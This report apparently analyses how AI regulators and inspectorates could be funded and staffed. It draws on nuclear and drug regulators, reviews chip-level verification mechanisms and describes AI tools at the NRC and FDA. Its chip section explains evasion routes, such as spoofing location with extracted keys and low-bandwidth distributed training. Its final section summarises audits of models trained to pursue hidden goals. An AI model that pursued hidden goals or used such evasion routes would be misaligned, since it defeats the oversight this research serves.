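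An applicant pays the NRC service fees for the hours that staff spend on its case, and every licence holder pays an annual fee. The NRC expected $189.4 million from service fees and $630.3 million from annual fees, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). Annual fees keep the income stable. Expected service fees fell by $16 million from the year before, but expected annual fees rose by $26.9 million, so expected total fee income grew slightly.

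The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still lost about 500 people, net, between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that 510 had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined, and that the agency was losing its most experienced people (FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*).

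In 2024 Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire directly, raise pay and award bonuses. In two years the agency used only the power to award bonuses, paying $335,000 to 18 people. Officials told GAO that they first needed to finish a reorganisation and a workforce plan, which the agency has delayed several times. Managers at an AI regulator could also leave special pay rules unused.

Fees don't prevent budget cuts either, since Congress still decides each year how much the NRC may spend. The White House has proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by 8.1%, or nearly $80 million, and eliminating 196 posts. If fees kept covering 84% of the budget, taxpayers would save only about $13 million. In an opinion article for Fierce Network, the analyst Stephen Saunders infers from this small saving that the administration wants a weaker regulator. That is possible, but reducing nuclear companies' costs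 is also a motive. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee that oversees the NRC, praised the proposed budget for reducing the costs industry pays, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*.

### What executive orders changed

President Trump changed how the NRC works but not its fees. One order in February 2025 let the White House budget office oversee the agency's rule-making, and another in May required shorter licensing deadlines. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes this as a gradual loss of independence. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, without giving a cause.

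The May order led to revisions of 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The letter supports efficient regulation but questions whether the agency has considered the changes' combined effect on safety. The first major rule, from October 2026, lets applicants reuse data from military and Energy Department reactor projects. Supporters called the old process slow and expensive, while critics feared the rule would bypass independent civilian oversight (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). The NRC says it will still review every application itself.

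The order also led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to cap what an applicant pays for a review. This gives companies more certainty, but it could discourage the agency from spending longer on a difficult case. The NRC charges $337 an hour, so the 27,000 hours originally estimated for the Kemmerer reactor would cost the applicant $9.1 million. If the fee were capped at that amount and the review ran 10% over, the agency would have to find about $0.9 million elsewhere.

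### The FDA's fees and the 2025 layoffs

Industry pays for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's human-drug programme. The law lets the FDA collect and spend prescription-drug fees only if its ordinary appropriations and its own spending on drug review stay above a minimum, which discourages Congress from using the fees to replace public money. An AI law could copy this rule.

During the 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, fees left over from earlier years let FDA staff keep reviewing applications that companies had already paid for. But the agency couldn't accept new applications that needed a fee, because it had no authority to collect that year's fees until Congress passed a budget.

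Fees gave less protection against layoffs. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 employees. The department said it would spare drug reviewers and inspectors, and it had good reason to, because the fees depend on meeting review deadlines. Yet the drug programme's staff fell by 14% between fiscal 2025 and 2026. The layoffs hit people who wrote drug policy and arranged inspectors' travel, and reviewers and inspectors rely on such colleagues. An AI regulator could similarly lose its lawyers and computing staff while keeping the same number of testers.

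### Do fees make a regulator dependent on industry?

Officials may go easy on companies whose fees pay their salaries, but the design of the fee matters a lot. Neither the FDA nor the NRC earns more by approving an application, because a drug company pays the FDA when it applies, whatever the agency decides, and the NRC bills for its time whether or not it issues a permit.

Companies can still influence the terms. Congress renews the prescription-drug fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates review deadlines with the industry. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines did more harm than the fees. A licensing law could charge fees without letting developers negotiate the deadlines.

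Relying on a few payers is a bigger danger. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, got its funding from fees on the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone paid 12% to 15% of them. Banks could also move to another regulator by changing their charter. The office saw serious problems at Washington Mutual but was slow to act on them. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

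If ten frontier developers paid an AI regulator's fees, each would pay 10% on average, and the largest would probably pay much more. But developers couldn't choose a different regulator if a federal law covered them all. The Treasury could collect a compulsory annual fee and pay the regulator a fixed amount, so that the regulator wouldn't have to cut staff immediately if a developer failed or left.

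The fee would also have to depend on company size. If ten companies equally split the roughly $90 million a year estimated earlier for a licensing body, each would pay $9 million. That is 1.8% of revenue for a developer with $500 million a year, but a negligible share for a much larger company.

### Money that doesn't need an annual vote

Congress tried to protect the CFPB, the consumer-finance regulator, from the annual budget process. The bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve for the money the bureau needs, up to a legal cap. Lenders argued that this was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in May 2024.

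The arrangement protected the bureau from Congress's appropriations committees but not from its own head. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, also the White House budget director, asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the next quarter and told staff to stop most work. He later tried to dismiss most of the staff, and the employees' union challenged the dismissals in court.

In 2025 Congress lowered the cap on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding by 46%, from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. It used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. That November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve had no earnings to transfer to the bureau because it was running at a loss. A judge rejected this argument in December, and in January 2026 Russell Vought, the bureau's acting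 director, requested $145 million from the Federal Reserve.

An AI regulator with the same kind of funding would be safe from a government shutdown or a late budget. The law could also protect it from a hostile director by making the transfer automatic, with no request needed. The director could still leave the money unspent, but courts would have a clearer rule to enforce.

### Late payments to international inspectors

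An international inspectorate usually depends on dues that its member countries must vote on and then pay. The IAEA has trouble with both. From the 1980s, its main Western contributors insisted on "zero real growth", which let the budget rise only with inflation. They later moved to "zero nominal growth", which allows no increase at all, according to an article by former officials in The Korea Times. With inflation at 3%, five years of a frozen budget would reduce what it can buy by about 14%.

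Voluntary contributions fill part of the gap, but donors can choose which work to support. A government could fund inspections of its rivals but not of its allies. Dues better protect the agency's independence because it decides how to spend them within the agreed programme.

But countries often pay their dues late. The United States and China, which owe 45% of the IAEA's budget between them, have both become less punctual. In November 2025 the agency's head described its cash position as serious, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). By the following May, members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025 (European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026)). A month later the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half of its members hadn't paid for 2026 (European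 Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026)).

A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind, so a large contributor can cause a crisis long before it faces any penalty. The OPCW is in similar trouble. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mostly because the United States hadn't paid in full (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). Its head told staff that it would pause operations in December. Prompt payment by smaller countries doesn't solve this. At the United Nations, 141 members had paid in full by the end of September, yet one member owed over 90% of the $1.46 billion in regular-budget arrears (Press Trust of India, *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch*, 2026).

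The MIRI agreement's technical body would be even more exposed, because at first only the United States and China would fund it. If they shared the cost equally, either could halve its income by paying late. Each could deposit a year's contribution in advance so that the body could keep working while diplomats dealt with any dispute.

A levy on chips could also fund inspections. The mixed inspection system described earlier would employ 2,050 to 5,010 people if it had the IAEA's ratio of support staff. At the NRC's cost per employee, it would cost $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion a year, or about $35 to $85 for each of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, so the levy would be 0.1% to 0.3% of the price each year. It would work best if the few chip makers paid the inspectorate directly at the time of sale, because governments could withhold the money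 if they collected it.

### Protecting money and protecting independence

Compulsory annual fees seem to protect a domestic regulator's income best, especially if a rule stops Congress from using them to replace public money. Automatic transfers would also protect the regulator from government shutdowns. Multi-year settlements help with planning, but a new government can reopen them. For an international body, advance deposits would be safer than dues that members can pay late.

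Different rules would help protect independence, such as fixed terms for leaders, limits on dismissing them, a duty to publish findings and a right to report directly to the legislature. None is fully reliable. Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner despite the commissioner's fixed term. But such rules make interference visible and give courts something to enforce. The American AI centre has had almost none of these protections, so the administration could change its leadership and suppress its reports without breaking any law on how the centre must operate.

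### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. From January they can set the agenda, call officials to testify and demand the centre's unpublished assessments. They can also try to attach conditions to its budget, such as requiring it to resume publishing.

The centre could plausibly get more money. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said in June that she would have supported $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. Republicans on the committee also voted for the smaller increase to $20 million, so the extra funding didn't depend entirely on a Democratic victory.

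The election doesn't guarantee any of this. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and the president can veto what passes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. It also isn't clear what Democrats will agree on. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

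Fiscal 2027 began in October, so the first budget the new Congress writes will be for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027, unless the old Congress leaves the 2027 budget unfinished. President Trump will still choose the centre's director and decide where its officials work until January 2029, unless Congress passes a law that restricts him.

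## Can controls built into chips and data centres replace inspectors?

Controls built into chips and data centres could take over a lot of routine inspection, but the strongest ones are years from being ready, and all of them create new work. The mixed system estimated earlier would need 640 to 1,565 inspectors at sites above 10 MW, and most of those sites would still have nobody watching between visits. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or beside a chip that report or limit what it does, could fill those gaps. People would still have to install them, check them for tampering and investigate alarms.

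### Locating a chip by signal delay

To check where a chip is, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

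Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from it in 4 milliseconds. The chip is at most 600 km away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. But it could be across the border in Malaysia. Servers in several cities would narrow the area, but not to a single building.

A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. If a busy network delays the same chip's reply to 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, a range that includes Shanghai. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, but if every reply is slow, someone has to call the owner or visit.

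Measuring signal delay would mainly save inspectors from visiting just to confirm that chips haven't moved. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run the checks for less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the replies, so software could add the check to many installed chips. The main weakness, as Scher and Thiergart point out, is that anyone who extracted the signing key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so inspectors would still need to examine some chips in person.

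Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection, because investigators would still have to find out who was using the chip. He also argues that owners could route the signals through other computers. But rerouting adds time, so it can't make a distant chip look closer unless the nearby computer also has the key.

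### Counting the computation

A meter in the chip would record how many operations the chip performs, so inspectors wouldn't have to work this out from logs and electricity bills. The H100 already counts its FLOP, but its engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to catch a dishonest owner. Ansari thinks a domestic regulator could use these counters if companies cooperate, but considers them the weakest option against a cheater.

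One stronger design puts a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure, to check everything that goes in or out. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. Another stronger design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip itself. Ten thousand circuits with 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that circuits this small leave too little room for protection against attack.

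A trustworthy meter would make it much easier for inspectors to account for a site's computation. If they could match all but 0.5% of the computation at a site with 10,000 H100s to declared jobs, a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP hidden in the remainder would take about 16 years. But the meter would measure only the total, so people would still have to check that the declared jobs were real and permitted. Most of the stronger designs would also have to wait for new chips.

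### Licences that expire

Chip makers could build the expiring licences mentioned earlier into a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it. Each licence would expire after a fixed time or number of FLOP. In one design Ansari describes, a chip without a current licence would run at 1% of its normal performance.

The length of the licence limits how much computing the chips can do after the regulator decides to stop a run. Ten thousand H100s can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, so a 30-day licence would let their owner finish a forbidden run. A seven-day licence would limit them to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP before it ran out. At 1% of their speed, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take almost eight years.

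Licences could also reduce the need to search for hidden chips, because a smuggled chip would become nearly useless without renewals. This is a big advantage over a meter, which doesn't help if nobody can read it. But licences work only on chips that have the mechanism, and the million or so existing chips that might stay unaccounted for don't have it. A firmware update could probably add a basic licence to chips like the H100, which already check that their firmware is genuine, but an owner who planned to cheat wouldn't install it.

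Officials would have to decide on renewals, keep the signing system secure and be available when an honest owner's renewal fails. Governments may also refuse to depend on chips that a rival can switch off. Several proposals would require more than one government to approve a large run, but Ansari found no prototype of such a system.

### Monitors outside the chip

Inspectors can attach power meters and network monitors to any chip, old or new. Power use shows whether chips are busy. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. Meters work well for confirming that switched-off chips stay off, which would otherwise take a guard or frequent visits. They are less reliable for telling whether busy chips are training a model, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training.

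A network limit is meant to make training impractical rather than to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. One such group of H100s would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a violator would have to link many groups.

Suppose each group of chips may send 0.4 megabytes a second, enough for about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) at four bytes each. To train a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) across several groups, the groups have to exchange updates to those parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one exchange is 200 gigabytes and takes 5.8 days, which would make training impractically slow.

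That margin may not last. Ansari cites research in which developers spread large training runs over connections with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If the same saving applied here, each exchange of updates would take 83 minutes. INTELLECT-1, a training run across distant sites, exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, so a patient violator might be able to work with 83-minute exchanges. Technicians would therefore have to lower the limit as methods improved. They would also have to find every cable and return to check for new ones.

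### Rerunning part of a declared job

Developers save snapshots of a model during training. A verifier can load one snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next snapshot. This is a much better test of the operator's account than reading logs.

Hourly snapshots divide a 100-day training run into 2,400 one-hour segments. If the developer had falsified 5% of them, rerunning 45 chosen at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one falsified segment. The reruns would take less than 2% of the original computation. If the original run used 10,000 H100s, a data centre with 1,000 could do them in about 19 days.

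Reruns can work with existing chips if the developer hands over the snapshots, code and data. Chips don't always give identical results for the same calculation, so engineers would have to decide how big a difference is suspicious. Staff would also have to run a data centre that both sides trusted. A rerun only checks jobs the operator declared, so inspectors would still need to know that the other chips had no time left for a secret run.

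### How ready are these mechanisms?

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear way to build them. Where earlier studies disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

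| Mechanism | Inspection task it reduces | Works with installed chips? | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Visiting to confirm that chips haven't moved | Yes, if they have secure hardware | Near-term in software; strong tamper resistance requires R&D |
| Metering | Estimating total computation | Weakly, through existing counters | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences | Finding diverted chips and stopping their use | Partly, through firmware updates | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D against a determined attacker |
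| Outside monitors | Watching a site between visits | Yes | Deployable for rough power readings; near-term for recognising AI work and limiting clusters |
| Reruns | Checking logs of declared jobs | Yes, if the owner supplies the records | Requires R&D |

Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training (which relies on reruns) and enforcement built into the chip. Of the review's six mechanisms for verifying an owner's claims, only physical inspection is fully in the top category.

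The review cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms. It would then take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If the companies started in January 2027, the mechanisms would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Deployment could be faster when measured by share of computing power. If the world's total computing power grew as fast as quarterly chip sales, about 2.5 times a year, and every new chip had the mechanism, chips without it would provide 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. But that 16% could still include all of today's 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for 2,000 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Regulators would need another way to enforce a cap on those chips until they wore out.

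The companies may also become harder to regulate while they develop the mechanisms. A few governments could impose a chip design today because only a small number of factories make advanced chips. Ansari warns that this advantage may shrink as China builds up its own industry, and that it might not last much longer than the mechanisms would take to develop.

No mechanism can be perfectly safe from an owner who has the chip in hand, but Ansari argues that it doesn't need to be. Tampering with chips one at a time is too expensive to repeat thousands of times, and it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as breaking an IAEA seal does. A flaw secretly introduced at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect a whole production run. An inspectorate would therefore need a laboratory to examine random samples of chips, and staff who understand chip manufacturing.

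### Why other researchers are more optimistic

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful than Ansari. They find that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify others, such as the rules on data-centre computation discussed earlier, after a few years of development.

Part of the disagreement is about access. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for immature technology by letting inspectors into data centres. Inspectors on site depend much less on the chips. Ansari instead asks which hardware mechanisms are ready to provide assurance against cheating. Both analyses consider cheating by powerful governments, so the disagreement isn't mainly about how capable the cheaters would be.

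The other big assumption is that engineers can add strong controls to existing chips. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in use. That would avoid most of the four-year wait for new chips. Almost a year and a half later, Ansari still classed the general approach as having no working prototypes. The estimate depended on someone making a serious effort, so this doesn't prove it wrong, but it is a reason to be careful about planning around it.

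Even on the optimistic view, controls built into chips and data centres are unlikely to replace inspectors soon. Governments that rely on existing hardware need more people inside data centres, at least for the first few years.

### Location checks in late 2026

Location checks are the closest of these mechanisms to wide use. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require them for advanced chips, but it wasn't yet law in early December 2026. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but the House and Senate hadn't settled the bill's final text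 by 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

The bill might not reduce inspections much. As drafted, it would allow chipmakers to track chips through site inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Chipmakers that chose site inspections would need more inspectors. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government when they suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, and officials would have to follow up on those reports.

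The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment.

Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software had been optional when Tom's Hardware described it in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. It checks that a chip is genuine and determines its location, partly from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU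 Locations* (2026). Converge Digest reported that it also records power use and how busy the chips are. At least for owners who cooperate, software location checks now look closer to deployable than Ansari's "near-term" rating suggests.

Fleet Intelligence runs on more than 100,000 chips, only about 0.5% of the world's total if each counts as one H100-equivalent. The data are meant to support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which officials still have to carry out (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*). The software doesn't report directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled stock by itself (TechCrunch, in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*). Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites, but it hasn't said what happens to a company that doesn't comply (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas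 now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

In a case from the same day, the server maker Gigabyte said that servers with Nvidia chips reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia. The software might have shown the move if it had been running on them. But if the new owner had removed it, the chips would have stopped reporting, and somebody would have had to notice and go to Malaysia. Visits can also fail. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company stopped selling to Megaspeed after someone blocked inspections of some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

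### Fewer visits, more alarms

Koopmanschap and Barten expect licences in firmware to reduce the need for inspectors, but they don't estimate by how much. Without remote monitoring, 1,000 medium-sized data centres would require roughly 400 inspectors, if each centre needed 40 inspector-days a year and each inspector spent 100 days a year in the field.

With monitoring, suppose that routine visits fall to 10 inspector-days a year, mostly for checking the equipment. Every alarm takes an analyst one day, and a quarter of alarms lead to a visit by two inspectors for two days. Analysts work 200 days a year. The system also needs 50 engineers to maintain the monitors, 30 laboratory staff and 20 people in a control room that never closes. These figures are all assumptions, and the number of alarms matters most:

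| Alarms per site per year | Inspector-days per site | Inspectors | Analysts | Engineers, laboratory and control room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | 10 | 100 | 230 |
| 12 | 22 | 220 | 60 | 100 | 380 |
| 52 | 62 | 620 | 260 | 100 | 980 |

If each site has one alarm a month, monitoring cuts inspector-days per site by 45% but total staff by only 5%. Above about 13 alarms a year per site, monitoring needs more staff than the visits it replaces. A site could easily exceed that rate. If each chip gave a false alarm only once a century, a site with 10,000 chips would still have 100 a year, unless the software could group or dismiss most of them.

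However, the monitored sites would be under constant observation, which quarterly visits can't provide. Keeping an inspector on duty around the clock at all 1,000 sites would take 5,000 people, far more than the 380 or even 980 needed with monitoring.

At data centres above 100 MW, automated monitors could cover nights and weekends, so each site might need two resident inspectors instead of five. For the 110 to 225 such sites assumed earlier, this would mean 330 to 675 fewer inspectors. But the remaining inspectors would have to live close enough to respond to an alarm at night.

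## Can AI tools do part of a regulator's work?

AI tools could handle some of the work that alarms, declarations and licence applications would create. Staff at the NRC and the FDA already use them to read, search and sort documents. However, most of the savings the two agencies have announced are self-reported and limited to single tasks, and people still have to check the tools' output.

### Six kinds of work

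| Work | What AI can speed up | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading applications | Summaries, searches, comparison with earlier cases | Judge whether the evidence is good enough |
| Finding inconsistencies | Flagging figures that differ between documents | Decide which differences matter and question the applicant |
| Choosing inspection targets | Ranking sites by risk | Set the criteria and visit some low-ranked sites anyway |
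| Running model tests | Writing, running and grading thousands of prompts | Choose what to test and confirm serious findings |
| Analysing logs | Screening millions of entries | Investigate what the tool flags and sample the rest |
| Making legal decisions | Finding precedents and drafting | Decide, sign and defend the decision in court |

The task in the last row most clearly needs an accountable person. A company that loses its licence can challenge the decision in court, where the agency has to give its reasons. NRC's *How We Are Using AI* rules out AI as a substitute for professional judgment or legal interpretation.

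An official can sign off on an automated decision without thinking about the case. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, warned that human review of such decisions isn't always meaningful. At the time, the Securities and Exchange Commission was using machine learning to look for insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency was trying automated selection of sites to inspect. Karanicolas wanted agencies to audit such pilots and retire the ones that failed.

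In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced its rules on federal AI use with memo M-25-21, which requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI and keep people in charge of it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or safety effects. An agency could probably argue that this definition excludes a chatbot that only summarises applications, even if reviewers rely heavily on the summaries.

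### SimplifAI at the NRC

The NRC launched its internal chatbot, SimplifAI, in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and uses NRC documents to answer questions, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026).

One use is reviewing requests to run an existing reactor at higher power, known as power uprates. According to Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, such a review covers about 120 technical areas. An AI tool called SimplifAI summarises the application, checks whether required parts are missing, and sorts the technical sections into three groups that help determine how closely staff examine them. Reviewers are also testing prompts that compare an application with earlier ones. The sorting carries the most risk, because a mistake could give a difficult section too little attention. But the prompt requires the tool to give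 the criterion behind each choice, so a reviewer can check the sorting.

Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, says AI is cutting months off nuclear licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). She may be right, but several other things changed at about the same time. The NRC faced new deadlines, began drafting its safety evaluations earlier, and cut its estimates of review time and resources by at least 15%, according to the NRC. To isolate the effect of AI, the agency would have to compare similar reviews done with and without it.

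The NRC's use of AI was also still limited. Sall said in March that most of its uses were pilots. In September the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said it was "exploring" AI in licensing and inspections, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. She wants to judge success by whether inspectors spend less time on administration and reviewers find information faster. Those measures would be much more informative than the number of AI tools in use.

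The largest claimed savings come from people who develop or test such tools. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, claims a 65% saving in time and up to 77% in labour for one proposed system. The NRIC, a national-laboratory programme for new reactors, forecasts that AI could shorten both drafting and regulatory review by up to 50%. None of these figures is an independent result.

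### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA uses AI much more widely. It launched its chatbot, Elsa, in June 2025, and the share of staff who regularly use generative AI rose from about 1% early that year to over 80%, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. Elsa summarises reports of side effects, compares drug labels and reviews trial plans. Since May 2026 the agency has been connecting it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 data systems, so staff no longer have to upload each document themselves.

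Some of the claimed time savings are very large. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said one reviewer had finished in six minutes a job that used to take two to three days (RAPS (2025)). The Decoder reports that administrative tasks went from ten days to 20 minutes in early pilots. An official said AI helped the agency process public-records requests 85% more efficiently, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). That could mean 85% more requests per hour, which would cut the time per request by 46%, or it could mean 85% less time per request, which is almost twice the saving.

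Officials put the accuracy of AI-assisted redaction at 98%, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). If the tool misses 2% of confidential passages, a release containing 1,000 such passages would expose 20 unless someone caught the mistakes. An AI regulator would hold descriptions of developers' security, so even one missed passage could be serious.

The best-known errors come from Elsa's first months. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reports that six current and former officials told CNN that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies. One said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." FDA officials had claimed in June 2025 that Elsa couldn't invent material when it worked from document libraries (RAPS). The agency's chief AI officer later acknowledged that Elsa, like many other AI tools, can invent material, but didn't address document libraries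 specifically (The Decoder). The FDA has since changed the underlying model and upgraded the tool, so we can't infer from these reports how often it makes such errors now.

Some problems would remain even with better citations. Steven Musser, an FDA food-safety official, pointed out that a tool may report 100 papers on one side and three on the other without accounting for the three being better studies. Its answer can also change when someone repeats the question.

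The FDA uses AI to pick low-risk facilities for one-day inspections. This can free inspectors for riskier sites, but a dangerous site with good paperwork could get only a short visit. The agency could measure how often that happens by fully inspecting a random sample of the low-risk sites. Officials don't think inspectors can rely on AI during the visit.

### From a faster task to a smaller staff

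A tool that makes one task much faster may save little of the total work. Suppose reading takes 40% of a review and AI halves the reading time:

0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

If a review takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent reading, a tool that halves the reading time saves 20 hours. If checking the tool's output takes 20 hours, nothing is saved. Even a tool that read everything instantly would save at most 40 hours, because the other 60 are spent on work such as tests, meetings and decisions.

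The table applies this to the starting estimate for an American AI licensing body, which was 40 resident inspectors, 90 person-years of reviews and an overhead of 2. It assumes that AI doesn't reduce the inspectors' work and that the number of support staff changes in proportion to the other staff.

| Checking, as a share of the original reading time | Hours per 100-hour review | Total staff |
|---|---|---|
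| No AI | 100 | 260 |
| 0% | 80 | 224 |
| 10% | 84 | 231 |
| 25% | 90 | 242 |
| 50% | 100 | 260 |
| 75% | 110 | 278 |

Halving the reading time would therefore free at most 36 people, or 14% of the staff. The saving could be larger where reading takes up more of the work. FDA officials said staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for reviews. If AI halved that time, total work would fall by about 25%, not counting the time spent checking the AI's output.

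The time needed to check an AI tool's work depends a lot on how the tool presents its answers. Suppose a reviewer reads a 208-page document at three minutes a page, and an AI summary cuts the reading time from 624 minutes to 312. If the summary makes 100 factual claims and checking each one against the original takes three minutes, checking takes 300 minutes and the reviewer saves only 12. If the tool links every claim to the right page and each check takes one minute, she saves 212 minutes.

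She could check a sample instead, but that is risky when a single error matters. If two of the 100 claims are false, checking 20 at random gives only a 36% chance of finding at least one. Sampling is better suited to estimating how reliable the tool is across many applications.

The FDA (2026) says its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analysis and outputs. If so, the checking must take up much of the time Elsa saves. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026), a commentary in a medical journal, warns that correcting errors could even lengthen reviews, and that layoffs could remove the people who do the checking. The FDA still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

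### Using AI to test AI

A regulator could also use AI agents to test the models it licenses. Anthropic tried this in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), where an agent had to identify the hidden goal that researchers had trained a model to pursue. A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. A different agent, which held many conversations with models, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

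Human teams did better than the agents in an earlier experiment with a similar hidden goal (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Three of the four teams found the goal, and the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Four teams are too few for a precise comparison, newer agents may do better, and Anthropic was testing its own tools. Still, because the agents succeeded 42% of the time, their failure to find a problem would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

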